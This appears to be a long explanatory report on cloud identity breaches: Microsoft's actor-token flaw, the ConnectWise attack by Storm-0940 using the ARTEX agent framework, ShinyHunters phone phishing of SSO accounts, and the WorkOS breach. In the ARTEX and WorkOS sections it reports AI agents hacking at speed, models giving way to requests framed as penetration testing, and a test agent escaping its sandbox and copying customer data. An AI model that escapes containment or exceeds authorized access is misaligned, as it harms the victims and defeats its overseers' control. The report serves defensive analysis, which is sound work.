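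As a top-level administrator, the attacker could have created accounts, given applications new permissions and reached everything behind the tenant's login, including email and files. Customers could not have prevented this, because their access rules did not apply to actor tokens. They also would have had no record of an attacker reading user details, security policies or the recovery keys for encrypted laptops. But changes usually left an entry in the tenant's log that paired a real administrator's name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a way to search for this mismatch.

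An attacker could also have moved quickly from one tenant to others. Many tenants have guest users from other organizations, and a guest's record contained the number needed to impersonate that person in their home tenant. Mollema estimated that an attacker could, within minutes, have collected enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first compromised, because its consultants are often guests in its customers' tenants. The speed is an estimate because he tested the individual steps only in tenants where he had permission, but he showed that a token from one tenant worked in others.

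Microsoft's national clouds were probably the exception. They run separately from its public cloud and use their own signing keys, so a token signed in the public cloud would probably have failed there. Mollema had no access to a national cloud to test this, but he thought the attack would probably have worked between two tenants in the same one. Separate keys can limit the damage even when the software that checks tokens is faulty.

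### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. On August 6 Microsoft added a second protection that stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. On September 4 it listed the flaw in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-55241. Mollema published the details on September 17.

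Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that this disguised a far greater threat, and The Stack called the notice "bare-bones". The notice was accurate about the repair but gave customers little idea of what they had been exposed to. Still, Microsoft did list the flaw, whereas the Board had complained in 2024 that cloud providers do not always list flaws they can fix without customers' help.

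According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is the best evidence available, but customers cannot check it, because an attacker who only read data would have left no trace in customers' logs. Mollema also does not say how far back Microsoft's records went. CVE-2025-55241 is therefore a demonstrated flaw with no known victims, unlike the stolen signing key, which Storm-0558 used in an attack.

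| | Storm-0558 attack, 2023 | CVE-2025-55241, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needed | A stolen signing key | An actor token from a tenant of their own |
| What the software failed to check | Whether the key belonged to the consumer or the business system | Which tenant the actor token came from |
| What it exposed | Essentially any Exchange Online account | Nearly every Entra ID tenant |
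| Known entry | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | None, apart from Mollema's tests |
| Known theft | About 60,000 State Department emails, and an unknown number from others | None |

### How Microsoft protects its signing keys now

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for both consumer and business access tokens into hardware security modules, which sign data without releasing the key. It had also automated key replacement in both systems, so a halt in manual replacement should no longer leave a consumer key active for years.

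Microsoft then began moving its signing services to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. It had moved the consumer service by April 2025 and about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID by November 2025. If a crash dump did leak the 2016 key, these changes address that weakness directly. They would also make many other kinds of theft harder, but nobody knows whether they close the route that Storm-0558 used.

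In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). A serious enough weakness in a signature algorithm could let an attacker forge tokens without stealing a key. But the companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public, so their statement does not show that anyone can forge the tokens that Microsoft, Okta or other vendors sign today.

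The 2025 flaw was in the software that accepted the actor token, which Entra ID had properly signed, so better key storage would not have prevented it. Microsoft's security program also aims to use standard identity software across its services, which should make such faults less common. In July 2025, Microsoft said it was removing insecure older methods of communication between its services. Two months later, Mollema pointed out that Microsoft had not disclosed how many services still used actor tokens.

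## The ConnectWise application used against Microsoft 365 customers in October 2026

On October 15, 2026, an intruder signed in to many organizations' Microsoft 365 tenants as ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup product that all of them had approved. The intruder had the product's own application credential and so, unlike Storm-0558, did not need to forge anything for Entra ID to accept the sign-ins as genuine. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, and reports that the group used AI agents to work faster.

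### How a backup product gets into thousands of tenants

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run other businesses' IT. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, copies a business's data so the provider can restore it after an accident or an attack. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your backup tool can read every mailbox. This week someone else did* that such a product needs broad permissions because it has to read every mailbox, stored file and Teams chat to copy them, and write to them to restore them.

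An administrator approves the application once in each tenant, and ConnectWise's own credential then works in all of them. Midnight Blizzard had crossed between Microsoft's tenants in the same way. The application's backups run without anyone logging in, so MFA does not apply to them.

More than 2,300 service providers were using Cloud Backup in October, and each may serve many businesses. Some of those businesses may not have known they depended on ConnectWise, because their provider had chosen the product.

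### From guessed passwords to a stolen credential

Storm-0940 has been stealing data since 2021, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). It usually gets in through password spraying or flaws in internet-facing systems. It then adds its own credentials to OAuth applications the victim already trusts, and uses them to collect email and other data.

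The group again tried passwords first. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations in the four days to October 14. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins, and the campaign did not succeed. That averages more than 460 failures per account, which is a lot for a technique meant to avoid lockouts. Midnight Blizzard was far more careful in 2023.

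The security company Huntress saw part of the same activity. On October 13 and 14, someone at one internet address sprayed passwords at four law firms and locked two accounts, but did not get in. The next day, the ConnectWise sign-ins came from that address.

Huntress's times suggest that the intruder had at least one of ConnectWise's application identities by 03:44 UTC on October 15, when a ConnectWise application began giving itself more privileges in one customer's tenant. The main run came between 06:13 and 08:34, when the intruder used the Cloud Backup credential to request access tokens in one tenant after another, a few seconds apart. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reported that Huntress interpreted this as a script working through a list.

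No public account explains how Storm-0940 got the credential. Huntress found that it was of a type kept in ConnectWise's own tenant, so it did not come from the customers. Yet ConnectWise said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). That is hard to reconcile with the theft, and with Microsoft's finding that the group had gained privileged access to ConnectWise's cloud infrastructure (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

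ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, later said that a couple of accounts in the company's test environment had lacked two-factor authentication. He did not say that the intruder had used one of those accounts. If so, the breach would resemble Midnight Blizzard's attack on Microsoft, in which the group got in through a test account without multifactor authentication.

The sign-ins also came from a commercial hosting company, whereas Cloud Backup normally connects from inside Microsoft's cloud. An automated check could have caught this difference, and a rule limiting the application to its usual network would probably have blocked the sign-ins. A similar address restriction might have protected Okta's service account in 2023.

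### How many tenants the intruder entered

Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. In "multiple" customer environments, Microsoft found that the group's agents then explored the directory of users and applications, added credentials to applications, and changed accounts, groups and administrator roles. Microsoft did not say how many tenants the group had compromised, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the group read or stole data.

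Huntress published counts of its own, which Heaton collected:

| What the figure counts | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Service providers affected when ConnectWise shut Cloud Backup down | More than 2,300 | ConnectWise |
| Tenants where the intruder attempted to sign in | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Tenants with sign-in activity from the intruder's address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
| Tenants with confirmed unauthorized sign-ins | 162 by October 16, later 173 | Huntress |
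| Tenants with follow-on activity | "Multiple" | Microsoft |
| Tenants that lost data | No figure | |

The first two numbers are close only by coincidence, because one is a count of service providers and the other is a count of tenants. Huntress presumably sees only the tenants it monitors, so 173 is probably a minimum.

Many reports described attempted break-ins as successful ones. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) objected to a headline claiming that an AI agent had "hacked" all 2,250 tenants. Three weeks later, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) said the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. That wording is defensible as a description of exposure, since the credential could have given access to any tenant that still trusted the application, but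 it is not evidence that the intruder entered all of them.

### What "2,900 a minute" measures

The best-known number from the attack is 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, and several other reports applied it to the ConnectWise breach. The confusion is understandable because it begins with Microsoft's own report, *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21. Microsoft first gives the figure as the peak rate of failed logins in the password campaign, but later writes that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute".

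The figure of 2,900 attempts a minute almost certainly belongs to the password campaign. At that rate, one attempt at each of 2,250 tenants would take 47 seconds, but Huntress watched the main run last for two hours and 21 minutes. Spreading the attempts over that time gives one every 3.8 seconds, which matches the gap of a few seconds that Huntress observed.

The ConnectWise sign-ins were probably much slower than the headlines suggest, at about 16 tenants a minute. The simplest explanation for the higher figure is that Microsoft's summary combined the peak speed of one attack with the size of the next. Alternatively, the agents might have made many attempts per tenant, or Microsoft might have measured a separate burst that Huntress did not see.

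### What AI agents changed

Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source program built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. The user names a target and a goal. One AI agent plans the next step, other agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and all record their findings in a shared map of the target. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and can use almost any. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which showed little resistance to requests presented as penetration testing.

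The main change was speed. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) described a ransomware case in which an attacker using agents finished in under ten hours what investigators would expect to take a human crew about two weeks. Microsoft pointed out that agents can also work through nights and weekends and try several routes at once.

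Agents' activity is conspicuous, however. The FBI noted that ARTEX produces heavy traffic that may well set off alerts, but leaves defenders little time to act on them. In 2023, Cloudflare's staff disabled the first account 35 minutes after an alert. That would be quick enough for many three-hour attacks if the alert came early. Okta's investigation took more than two weeks to find the intruder, which would be too slow. At ConnectWise, the main run of sign-ins ended on the day the company first noticed suspicious activity, two days before it found the misuse of its application identities.

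It is less clear how much of the ConnectWise attack needed AI. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found its data consistent with Microsoft's account, but described a human operator steering scripted tools. Someone with a working credential can go through a list of tenants using a short conventional program. Agents probably helped more with exploring each tenant afterward, because every tenant has different applications, administrators and settings.

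The agents still needed a trusted credential. More than 151,000 password attempts failed before one vendor's credential gave access to at least 173 tenants. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes another agent-driven attack on cloud systems, three weeks earlier, that also relied on application identities the attacker had already compromised.

But agents can speed up the search for that credential. The FBI reports that ARTEX has been used to find administrators' passwords in the code of web pages and to enter applications that accepted unsigned login statements. A forgotten secret that a human intruder might never have found is therefore a bigger risk than it used to be.

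### Where else ARTEX has turned up

A Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on October 8, after reports of abuse. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies of the code, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). In early November, researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and there are probably more panels hidden behind firewalls.

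Criminals used ARTEX against South Korean financial companies and took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that another group, VAPOR PANDA, used it against high-value targets. In late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) added Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and three other groups to the known users, besides Storm-0940. Microsoft found that these groups used ARTEX to speed up their existing methods, which fits the pattern at ConnectWise.

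In October, the security company Wiz saw an attacker running ARTEX against login systems at several IT and software vendors, including systems built on Okta, Entra ID and Amazon's Cognito. The activity overlapped with Storm-0940's, and the agent repeatedly looked for ways around authentication and for the vendors' customer data. Wiz reported no successful break-ins. An ARTEX agent was also involved in that month's breach of WorkOS, which handles logins for other software companies.

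### ConnectWise's shutdown

ConnectWise discovered the unauthorized access to its application identities on October 17 and suspended Cloud Backup and two related services that day. Because the attack had spread through a shared credential, cutting off the application stopped the intruder from using it in any tenant. The suspension left customers without new backups for 11 days. ConnectWise found no sign that the intruder had compromised existing archives, which it keeps encrypted and separate.

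The service returned on October 28. In an interview for *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026), Raissipour said ConnectWise had replaced all the service's keys, required two-factor authentication on test accounts as well as production ones, added monitoring, and reviewed its code for flaws. It had seen no malicious activity in the service since October 17.

ConnectWise also registered a new application under its own name. The old one was still under SkyKick's name, and Microsoft took a couple of extra days to check that ConnectWise was not a scammer posing as SkyKick. Customers then had to connect the new application to their tenants.

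These changes make the stolen credential useless, but they don't limit what an attacker could do with another one, because a backup product still needs to read and write nearly everything. Raissipour acknowledged that no one can guarantee that an environment is perfectly safe.

### Why disconnecting the product may not be enough

Huntress advised every organization with the application to disable it at once. That was the right first step, but disabling the application removes only the access that came through Cloud Backup.

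In the tenant that Huntress examined in detail, a second ConnectWise application, used to manage Teams, gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft 365. It then added new credentials to two other applications that the customer trusted. Anyone holding those credentials could still get in after the customer deleted every ConnectWise product. Any new user account or administrator role that the intruder set up would also still give access.

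Credentials like these are easy to miss because an application in Entra ID can have several at once, and the legitimate one keeps working. A customer has to check all its applications, including those from other vendors, for credentials, roles and group memberships that nobody can account for. The check has to be thorough because an intruder can keep access through anything it misses. At Cloudflare in 2023, an intruder kept access for most of a day after staff had disabled the first account.

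ConnectWise cannot make these checks for its customers. Raissipour said the company cannot see into their Microsoft 365 tenants, because an intruder posing as the application would connect to Microsoft directly. The work therefore falls to the service providers, each with many tenants to check, and to businesses that hired a provider because they had no IT staff.

Finding out whether the intruder took anything is even harder. A backup application normally reads thousands of emails, so the volume alone would not look suspicious. The best clue is the network address the requests came from, which a customer can check only if it still has the logs.

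## Phone calls that capture single sign-on accounts

In January 2026, criminals phoned employees at large companies, posed as IT staff, and talked them into logging in on copies of their employers' Okta, Microsoft or Google login pages. An extortion group called ShinyHunters said it was behind the calls.

The callers had not breached Okta or any other identity vendor, although some reports described this as an "Okta" campaign. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, wrote in *Guidance from the Frontlines* that the break-ins did not result from a vulnerability in vendors' products or infrastructure. Each successful call captured one employee's account at one company, so the callers had to start again with each victim, though they could repeat their method almost unchanged. At ConnectWise, by contrast, a single stolen credential worked in every tenant that trusted it.

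### How a call captures an account

The most detailed description comes from Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026), a series of research posts. One post, based on material from an unnamed source, examines Work Panel, a program criminals use to run this kind of operation.

The caller first looks up an employee's job title and direct phone number in a commercial directory of business contacts. ShinyHunters probably also uses records from earlier thefts to make its calls believable, according to Feminella and Xiang in *ShinyHunters Fast-Tracks SaaS Access with Subdomain Impersonation*. The caller then gives the employee a reason to log in, such as an urgent password reset. Since October 2026, some callers have sent employees to web addresses that combine the company's name with the word "legal", as if the request came from its lawyers.

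The employee opens a fake login page with the company's logo and colours, which Work Panel copies from the real page. A second criminal, the manager, receives whatever the employee types and can enter it on the real page. The manager then makes the fake page request whichever second proof of identity the real one requires, while the caller explains each step.

The callers never see the passwords they help steal, so they can't sell them to a competitor. This makes the callers easy to replace, and criminals recruit them through advertisements on the messaging service Telegram. Okta thinks AI tools probably helped write Work Panel, which can set up a fake site for a new target within minutes.

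After getting in, intruders often register their own device for MFA, according to Mandiant. They can then return without another call, even if the employee changes the password.

### What one account opens

An intruder who captures an employee's SSO account sees the same menu of applications that the employee does. The menu may include email, shared files and the customer database, and most applications will open without another password. Obsidian Security's *Behind the Breach* describes an intruder who quickly listed every application that a captured Okta account could open, apparently to find valuable data.

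Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, records that one group of callers got into accounts at Okta customers and downloaded files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services. The group then harassed the victims' staff to press for payment.

An attacker can extort a company without capturing an administrator's account, because even a salesperson may be able to read much of the customer database. The company can limit the damage by restricting what each employee can reach and by allowing sensitive applications to open only on devices it manages. A device rule of this kind kept the intruder in Okta's 2023 breach out of BeyondTrust's administrator console.

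### The ShinyHunters campaigns

In an earlier campaign that began in May 2025, ShinyHunters used phone calls to trick employees into connecting a malicious application to their company's Salesforce system, which holds customer records (Krebs on Security, 2025). By capturing SSO accounts instead, the group could reach Salesforce and everything else behind the same login.

In January 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the group had set up infrastructure to target more than 100 organizations, including Atlassian, Canva, Epic Games and Moderna. ZeroFox's *Possible ShinyHunter SSO Phishing Campaign Identified* (2026) counted only six organizations on the group's leak site, where it publishes stolen data to pressure victims. DataBreaches.Net's *ShinyHunters group opens new dark web leak site* reported that the group had posted data allegedly from Crunchbase, SoundCloud and Betterment.

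Google's analysts track "ShinyHunters" activity as three separate clusters, according to Mandiant's *Vishing for Access*, so several crews may be using the name.

In July, Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health care organizations, reported a rise in successful attacks on Okta, Microsoft Entra and Google accounts. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (2026) named Medtronic, DentaQuest, iRhythm and One Medical among the companies affected by recent attacks. These names are better supported than those that appear only on a leak site, but the article does not explain how the intruders got into each company or what they took.

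The callers also targeted security companies. In August, ReliaQuest, where Feminella and Xiang had studied the group's methods, described an attack on itself and linked it to ShinyHunters. According to Muncaster (2026) in *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident*, the company denied reports that the group had compromised its systems.

### Inception and the problem of unconfirmed victims

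Two arrests in September disrupted ShinyHunters, and its leak site went offline. *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Okta tracked one crew that had supplied the site with victims. Between March and September, the crew's victims appeared on the site one to 28 days after the crew registered fake login addresses for them.

The crew kept registering addresses in October and early November. On November 16, a new leak site called Inception appeared and listed organizations for which the crew had registered addresses six to 19 days earlier. Okta concluded that the crew had "very likely" changed its brand, where "very likely" means a probability of 80% to 95%. Okta did not conclude that the crew runs Inception, because the crew may only be working with whoever does.

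Inception denies the link to ShinyHunters, according to *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026). The denial is weak evidence, since the arrests gave any former associate of ShinyHunters a reason to deny the connection. But outsiders must rely mainly on Okta's analysis. The security company ReversingLabs studied the same campaign and did not tie Inception to an older group, according to ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026).

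Inception claimed seven victims within days: AMD, Cigna Healthcare, Henry Schein, Paychex, PepsiCo, AutoZone and Lucid Motors. As of November 25, none had confirmed a breach. ReversingLabs found that someone had registered fake addresses for the listed companies before Inception named them. This suggests that callers targeted the companies, but it does not show that anyone got in.

ReversingLabs also found addresses for dozens of other brands, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These addresses show only that someone was preparing to deceive the companies' employees.

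Another site using the ShinyHunters name appeared on November 23. *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described the group's return as unverified. The security company Cyble later judged the site genuine, partly because of its signing keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026). Cyble dismissed two other claimants as imposters relisting old breaches.

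The published numbers therefore describe very different things:

| Type of evidence | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Organizations that ShinyHunters had set up to target in January 2026 | More than 100 |
| Preparation | Fake "legal" addresses seen since October 2026 | More than 70 |
| Claimed theft | Entries on the ShinyHunters site from October 2025 to mid-October 2026 | 161 |
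| Claimed theft | Companies on the Inception site by November 21, 2026 | 7 |
| Reported attack | Health care companies that SC Media named in July 2026 | 4 |

The second figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' research team, as reported in The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The 161 entries are not a count of captured SSO accounts, because ShinyHunters also steals data through suppliers and almost certainly listed victims of other groups.

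### Why codes fail and passkeys hold

A one-time code does not show that the employee is on the right website, so a caller can use a stolen code just as an automated fake page can. Push approvals fail for a similar reason, because the employee expects the prompt that the caller has just announced and approves it.

Many companies have strengthened push approvals with number matching, in which the employee must enter a number from the login page into the phone app. This helps when a prompt appears unexpectedly. But an attacker logging in on the real page can see the number and relay it to the employee through the caller or the fake page.

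Passkeys and hardware keys protect against these calls because they respond only to the real site, so the employee has no code to read out. The kit that Okta linked to Inception was not designed to bypass them.

Okta sells FastPass, a phishing-resistant login, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the conclusion follows from how the technology works, and Health-ISAC gives the same advice. Attackers' attempts to steer employees away from these logins also support it. In August 2026, Okta found a fake login page that told employees their hardware key might need to be registered again, to get them to use a code instead. In 2025, other attackers told employees not to use FastPass.

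This trick, called an MFA downgrade, works only if the company still accepts the weaker method. To prevent it, a company that gives everyone a hardware key also has to stop accepting codes and push approvals, at least for important applications.

In *Advanced security isn’t stopping ancient phishing tactics*, Beek describes a 26-month study in which Okta's researchers used failed FastPass logins to detect phishing. They found that even companies with advanced security remained vulnerable.

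### Resets and other ways around a passkey

Employees lose the phones and security keys they use to sign in, so every company needs a way to restore their access. A caller can exploit this by pretending to be an employee who has lost a key and persuading the help desk to register a new device. The caller can then sign in without the original key, however secure it is.

Health-ISAC advises help desks to check identity through a separate channel and never to complete a reset on the same call in which it was requested. Staff might call the employee back on a number already on file. This takes longer and will frustrate an employee who is locked out before a meeting, but it removes the time pressure that fraudulent callers rely on.

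Attackers can also use self-service password resets. Since at least June 2026, one group has been starting the "forgot password" process while on the phone with an employee and persuading the employee to approve the reset. The group doesn't seem to need a fake login page. It chooses companies that let employees reset their own passwords and accept a code or push approval as proof of identity.

Since April 2026, callers have also used passkeys as a pretext, telling employees of Microsoft customers that they need to register a new one. A fake site leads the employee through what looks like registration, while the attacker probably adds their own passkey to the real account. Okta inferred this from the site's code and had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account.

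Okta's data suggest that these attacks are becoming more common. Until 2025, most of the social engineering Okta saw aimed to collect passwords and codes through fake IT support. Of six groups it described in July 2026, three got in through the registration of new login methods and three through password resets. One in five of its recent customer warnings concerned a fake address containing the word "passkey".

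*What Okta and Microsoft's Approaches Tell Us About the Future of Identity* (Painter, 2026) likewise argues that stronger logins push attackers toward registration and recovery. Painter heads Nametag, an identity company, but the pattern in Okta's data is consistent with the argument.

Okta recommends that employees register at least two phishing-resistant devices and use one to approve any change to the other. Someone who loses both may have to show government identification and pass a live check. Having a second device should make resets rarer, but the company must still protect the reset process.

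Attackers can also get around passkeys without a reset. Some services let a person approve a login on a television or other device by entering a short code on their phone or computer. An attacker can start such a login and give the employee the code over the phone. The employee then logs in on the genuine site, where their passkey works normally, and the attacker's program gets access. The security company Push Security measured a 15-fold increase in this type of attack on Microsoft 365 users in early 2026, according to Okta. Companies that do not need this kind of login can turn it off.

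### How many organizations use stronger logins

Passkey adoption is growing, but many people who know about passkeys still don't use them at work. In an October 2026 survey by Okta and the hardware-key maker Yubico, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, yet 43% still logged in to work with passwords (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reported that nearly one in four security professionals said MFA was optional at their company. These figures are self-reported, but security staff have little reason to exaggerate their employers' weaknesses.

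Okta also counts logins directly, and those made with FastPass grew 81% in a year, according to SecurityBrief UK, although a large percentage increase can still leave most logins unprotected. Okta also estimated that threats were growing 6.3 times faster than organizations were adopting strong protection. That figure is less useful because "threats" could mean attempts, attackers or successful break-ins, and because Okta sells this kind of protection.

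In October, Okta published another report on how often attackers use different kinds of account takeover. According to *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller, 2026), its main conclusion was that attackers use AI more often and in more ways, but their priority is still to defeat identity controls. The phone campaigns fit this conclusion, since AI may have helped build the software but a person still made the call.

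### What identity vendors can do

According to Okta, ConnectWise disabled seven of its application integrations with Microsoft in October, which stopped the intruder from using them in any tenant. Identity vendors cannot stop the callers in the same way, because each captured account is a separate breach that the victim has to find and close.

But widely used vendors do make the callers' work easier. Once criminals have built a convincing Okta page, they can adapt it to thousands of companies by changing the logo and colours. Work Panel comes with templates for Okta, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce. A less common login system offers only limited protection, since the callers copied a NetIQ product to build a page aimed at Lucid Motors.

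A large vendor can also see attackers' preparations across many customers. In July 2026, Okta sent 736 warnings to customers whom attackers were targeting or seemed about to target. When Okta checked, 83% of the malicious addresses and other signs it had shared were not yet flagged as malicious in VirusTotal, a service that combines many security companies' findings. Vendors can change their defaults as well. Since May 2026, Microsoft has let administrators prompt employees to set up passkeys, and in some cases the prompts are on by default.

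## The WorkOS breach of October 2026

WorkOS connects Claude, ChatGPT and many other software products to their business customers' login systems. On October 30, 2026, a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the company's systems. An AI agent had just copied records in bulk through an internal sales tool. It was built with ARTEX, the hacking program used in the ConnectWise attack, and a security researcher later said the agent had escaped from a test. WorkOS found that the breach affected only sales and support data.

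### What WorkOS does

A company that buys Claude for its staff usually wants them to log in through the company's identity provider. Customers use different providers, so a software maker has to connect to many of them. An engineering manager at the software company Chromatic, quoted on WorkOS's customer page, said each connection took two to four hours with an in-house system.

WorkOS sells a single connection to more than 50 identity providers, staff directories and similar systems. It acts as a federation proxy, passing logins between a product and the identity provider of an employer that uses it. It also offers directory synchronization, which adds and removes accounts in the product when the employer's staff list changes.

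Anthropic's help page *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* names WorkOS as the company's provider for SSO setup and domain verification, which confirms that a customer owns its email domain. The page covers Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and the Claude Console, where developers manage their use of Anthropic's models. Okta's *Configure SAML 2.0 for Claude* says a WorkOS dialog will open during setup. A single login to Claude can therefore depend on Okta, WorkOS and Anthropic.

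OpenAI's use of WorkOS is less clear. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of suppliers that handle customers' data, current as of June 2026, lists WorkOS under "cross-domain identity management" (keeping accounts in sync with an employer's directory) and Okta's Auth0 for user authentication. But OpenAI's *SSO Overview* sent customers to WorkOS for the full list of supported identity providers, which suggests that WorkOS was also involved in logins. By December 4, OpenAI had rewritten its guidance without naming WorkOS, though that alone does not show that OpenAI had stopped using it.

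| Company | Products | What the company says it uses WorkOS for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Team, Claude Enterprise and Claude Console | Domain verification and SSO setup |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business | Cross-domain identity management |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Enterprise Pro | SSO |
| Cursor, an AI coding company | Its whole login system | Login and signup |

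The last two rows come from executives' testimonials on WorkOS's customer page, which may be out of date.

### Customer login and staff login

An AI lab has one login system for its customers and another for its staff. A bank analyst who opens Claude might log in through WorkOS and the bank's identity provider, while an Anthropic engineer who opens the company's source code would log in through whatever system Anthropic uses for its employees. The help pages and supplier list above describe WorkOS's role only in customer logins.

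An intruder who gets through the customer login may be able to read a company's chats and uploaded files, while one who gets through the staff login may be able to reach the lab's code, research or model weights. News coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, called WorkOS the company that guards the entrance for OpenAI and Anthropic, which readers could easily take to mean the entrance to the labs' internal systems.

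But the separation can fail because a lab's staff also use its products. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reported that researchers had combined a flaw in forum software with a weakness in OpenAI's SSO to reach internal systems. According to Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, the researchers took over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and used them to reach an internal code repository.

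This was authorized research. The team proved its access by proposing a harmless code change and then stopped, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. Trent places the weakness in OpenAI's own login system, and neither source implicates WorkOS. But the case shows that an employee's product account can give access to internal systems if the lab has connected the two.

### From a suspected attack to a runaway test

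The agent's first confirmed access to the sales tool was on October 25, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The agent retrieved records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and took the tool off the internet. By the end of the next day, WorkOS had also replaced or revoked the credentials for the services connected to the tool.

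WorkOS did not yet know who was responsible. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on November 2, said the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, and it linked to reports about AI agents in real intrusions. It was reasonable to suspect an attack, since several hacking groups were using ARTEX by then, but Antipov noted that no evidence linked the breach to one of them, VAPOR PANDA.

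The researcher contacted WorkOS after reading the first bulletin. They said they had been using ARTEX to run cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how well AI systems can hack, when the agent left its isolated test environment. They gave the company details and times of the agent's requests, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to WorkOS's logs.

The matching logs are good evidence that the agent belonged to this researcher, but weaker evidence that the breach was an accident, because a record of the agent's actions doesn't show what its operator intended. The claim that the researcher deleted all the data and shared none of it also rests on their word. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly explained how the agent escaped, which AI model it used or what safeguards the researcher had in place.

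The five days between the first access and the bulk retrieval are also puzzling, though the researcher may have left the agent unwatched or run it more than once. An accident is still plausible. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents using the two companies' models had taken unauthorized actions during security evaluations.

### The four faults

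WorkOS named four faults in its second bulletin:

1. The tool's access controls were too loose, so anyone on the internet who found its programming interface could send it requests.
2. The interface accepted a weak, predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. WorkOS's controls had not stopped it from reaching the live tool.
3. The interface did not limit how quickly a user could make requests, so the agent could copy records in bulk.
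4. WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the agent soon enough. An employee noticed the activity five days after the first access, when the bulk retrieval was already over.

Fixing either of the first two problems would probably have kept this agent out. A rate limit would only have slowed the copying, though that might have given staff time to notice it. Better monitoring would have helped most between October 25 and 30, when the agent had access but had not yet started the bulk retrieval.

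WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform, but this tool still ran on an old one that lacked the newer platform's protections. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when its improved security rules did not yet cover an old test tenant. The WorkOS tool was also a valuable target because it combined data from the company's sales, support and messaging systems, so one weak credential gave access to records from all of them.

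According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools on October 31. It is moving the remaining tools to the newer platform, and adding alerts for unusual access and controls to keep development credentials out of live systems. On November 3 it began regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX. That seems sensible, since attackers can run the same program against those systems.

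### What the agent could reach and what it took

WorkOS lists four kinds of exposed information:

- names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers of business contacts
- customers' account histories and other sales information
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers
- data on how customers used WorkOS's products, including whether their login connections and directories were working properly

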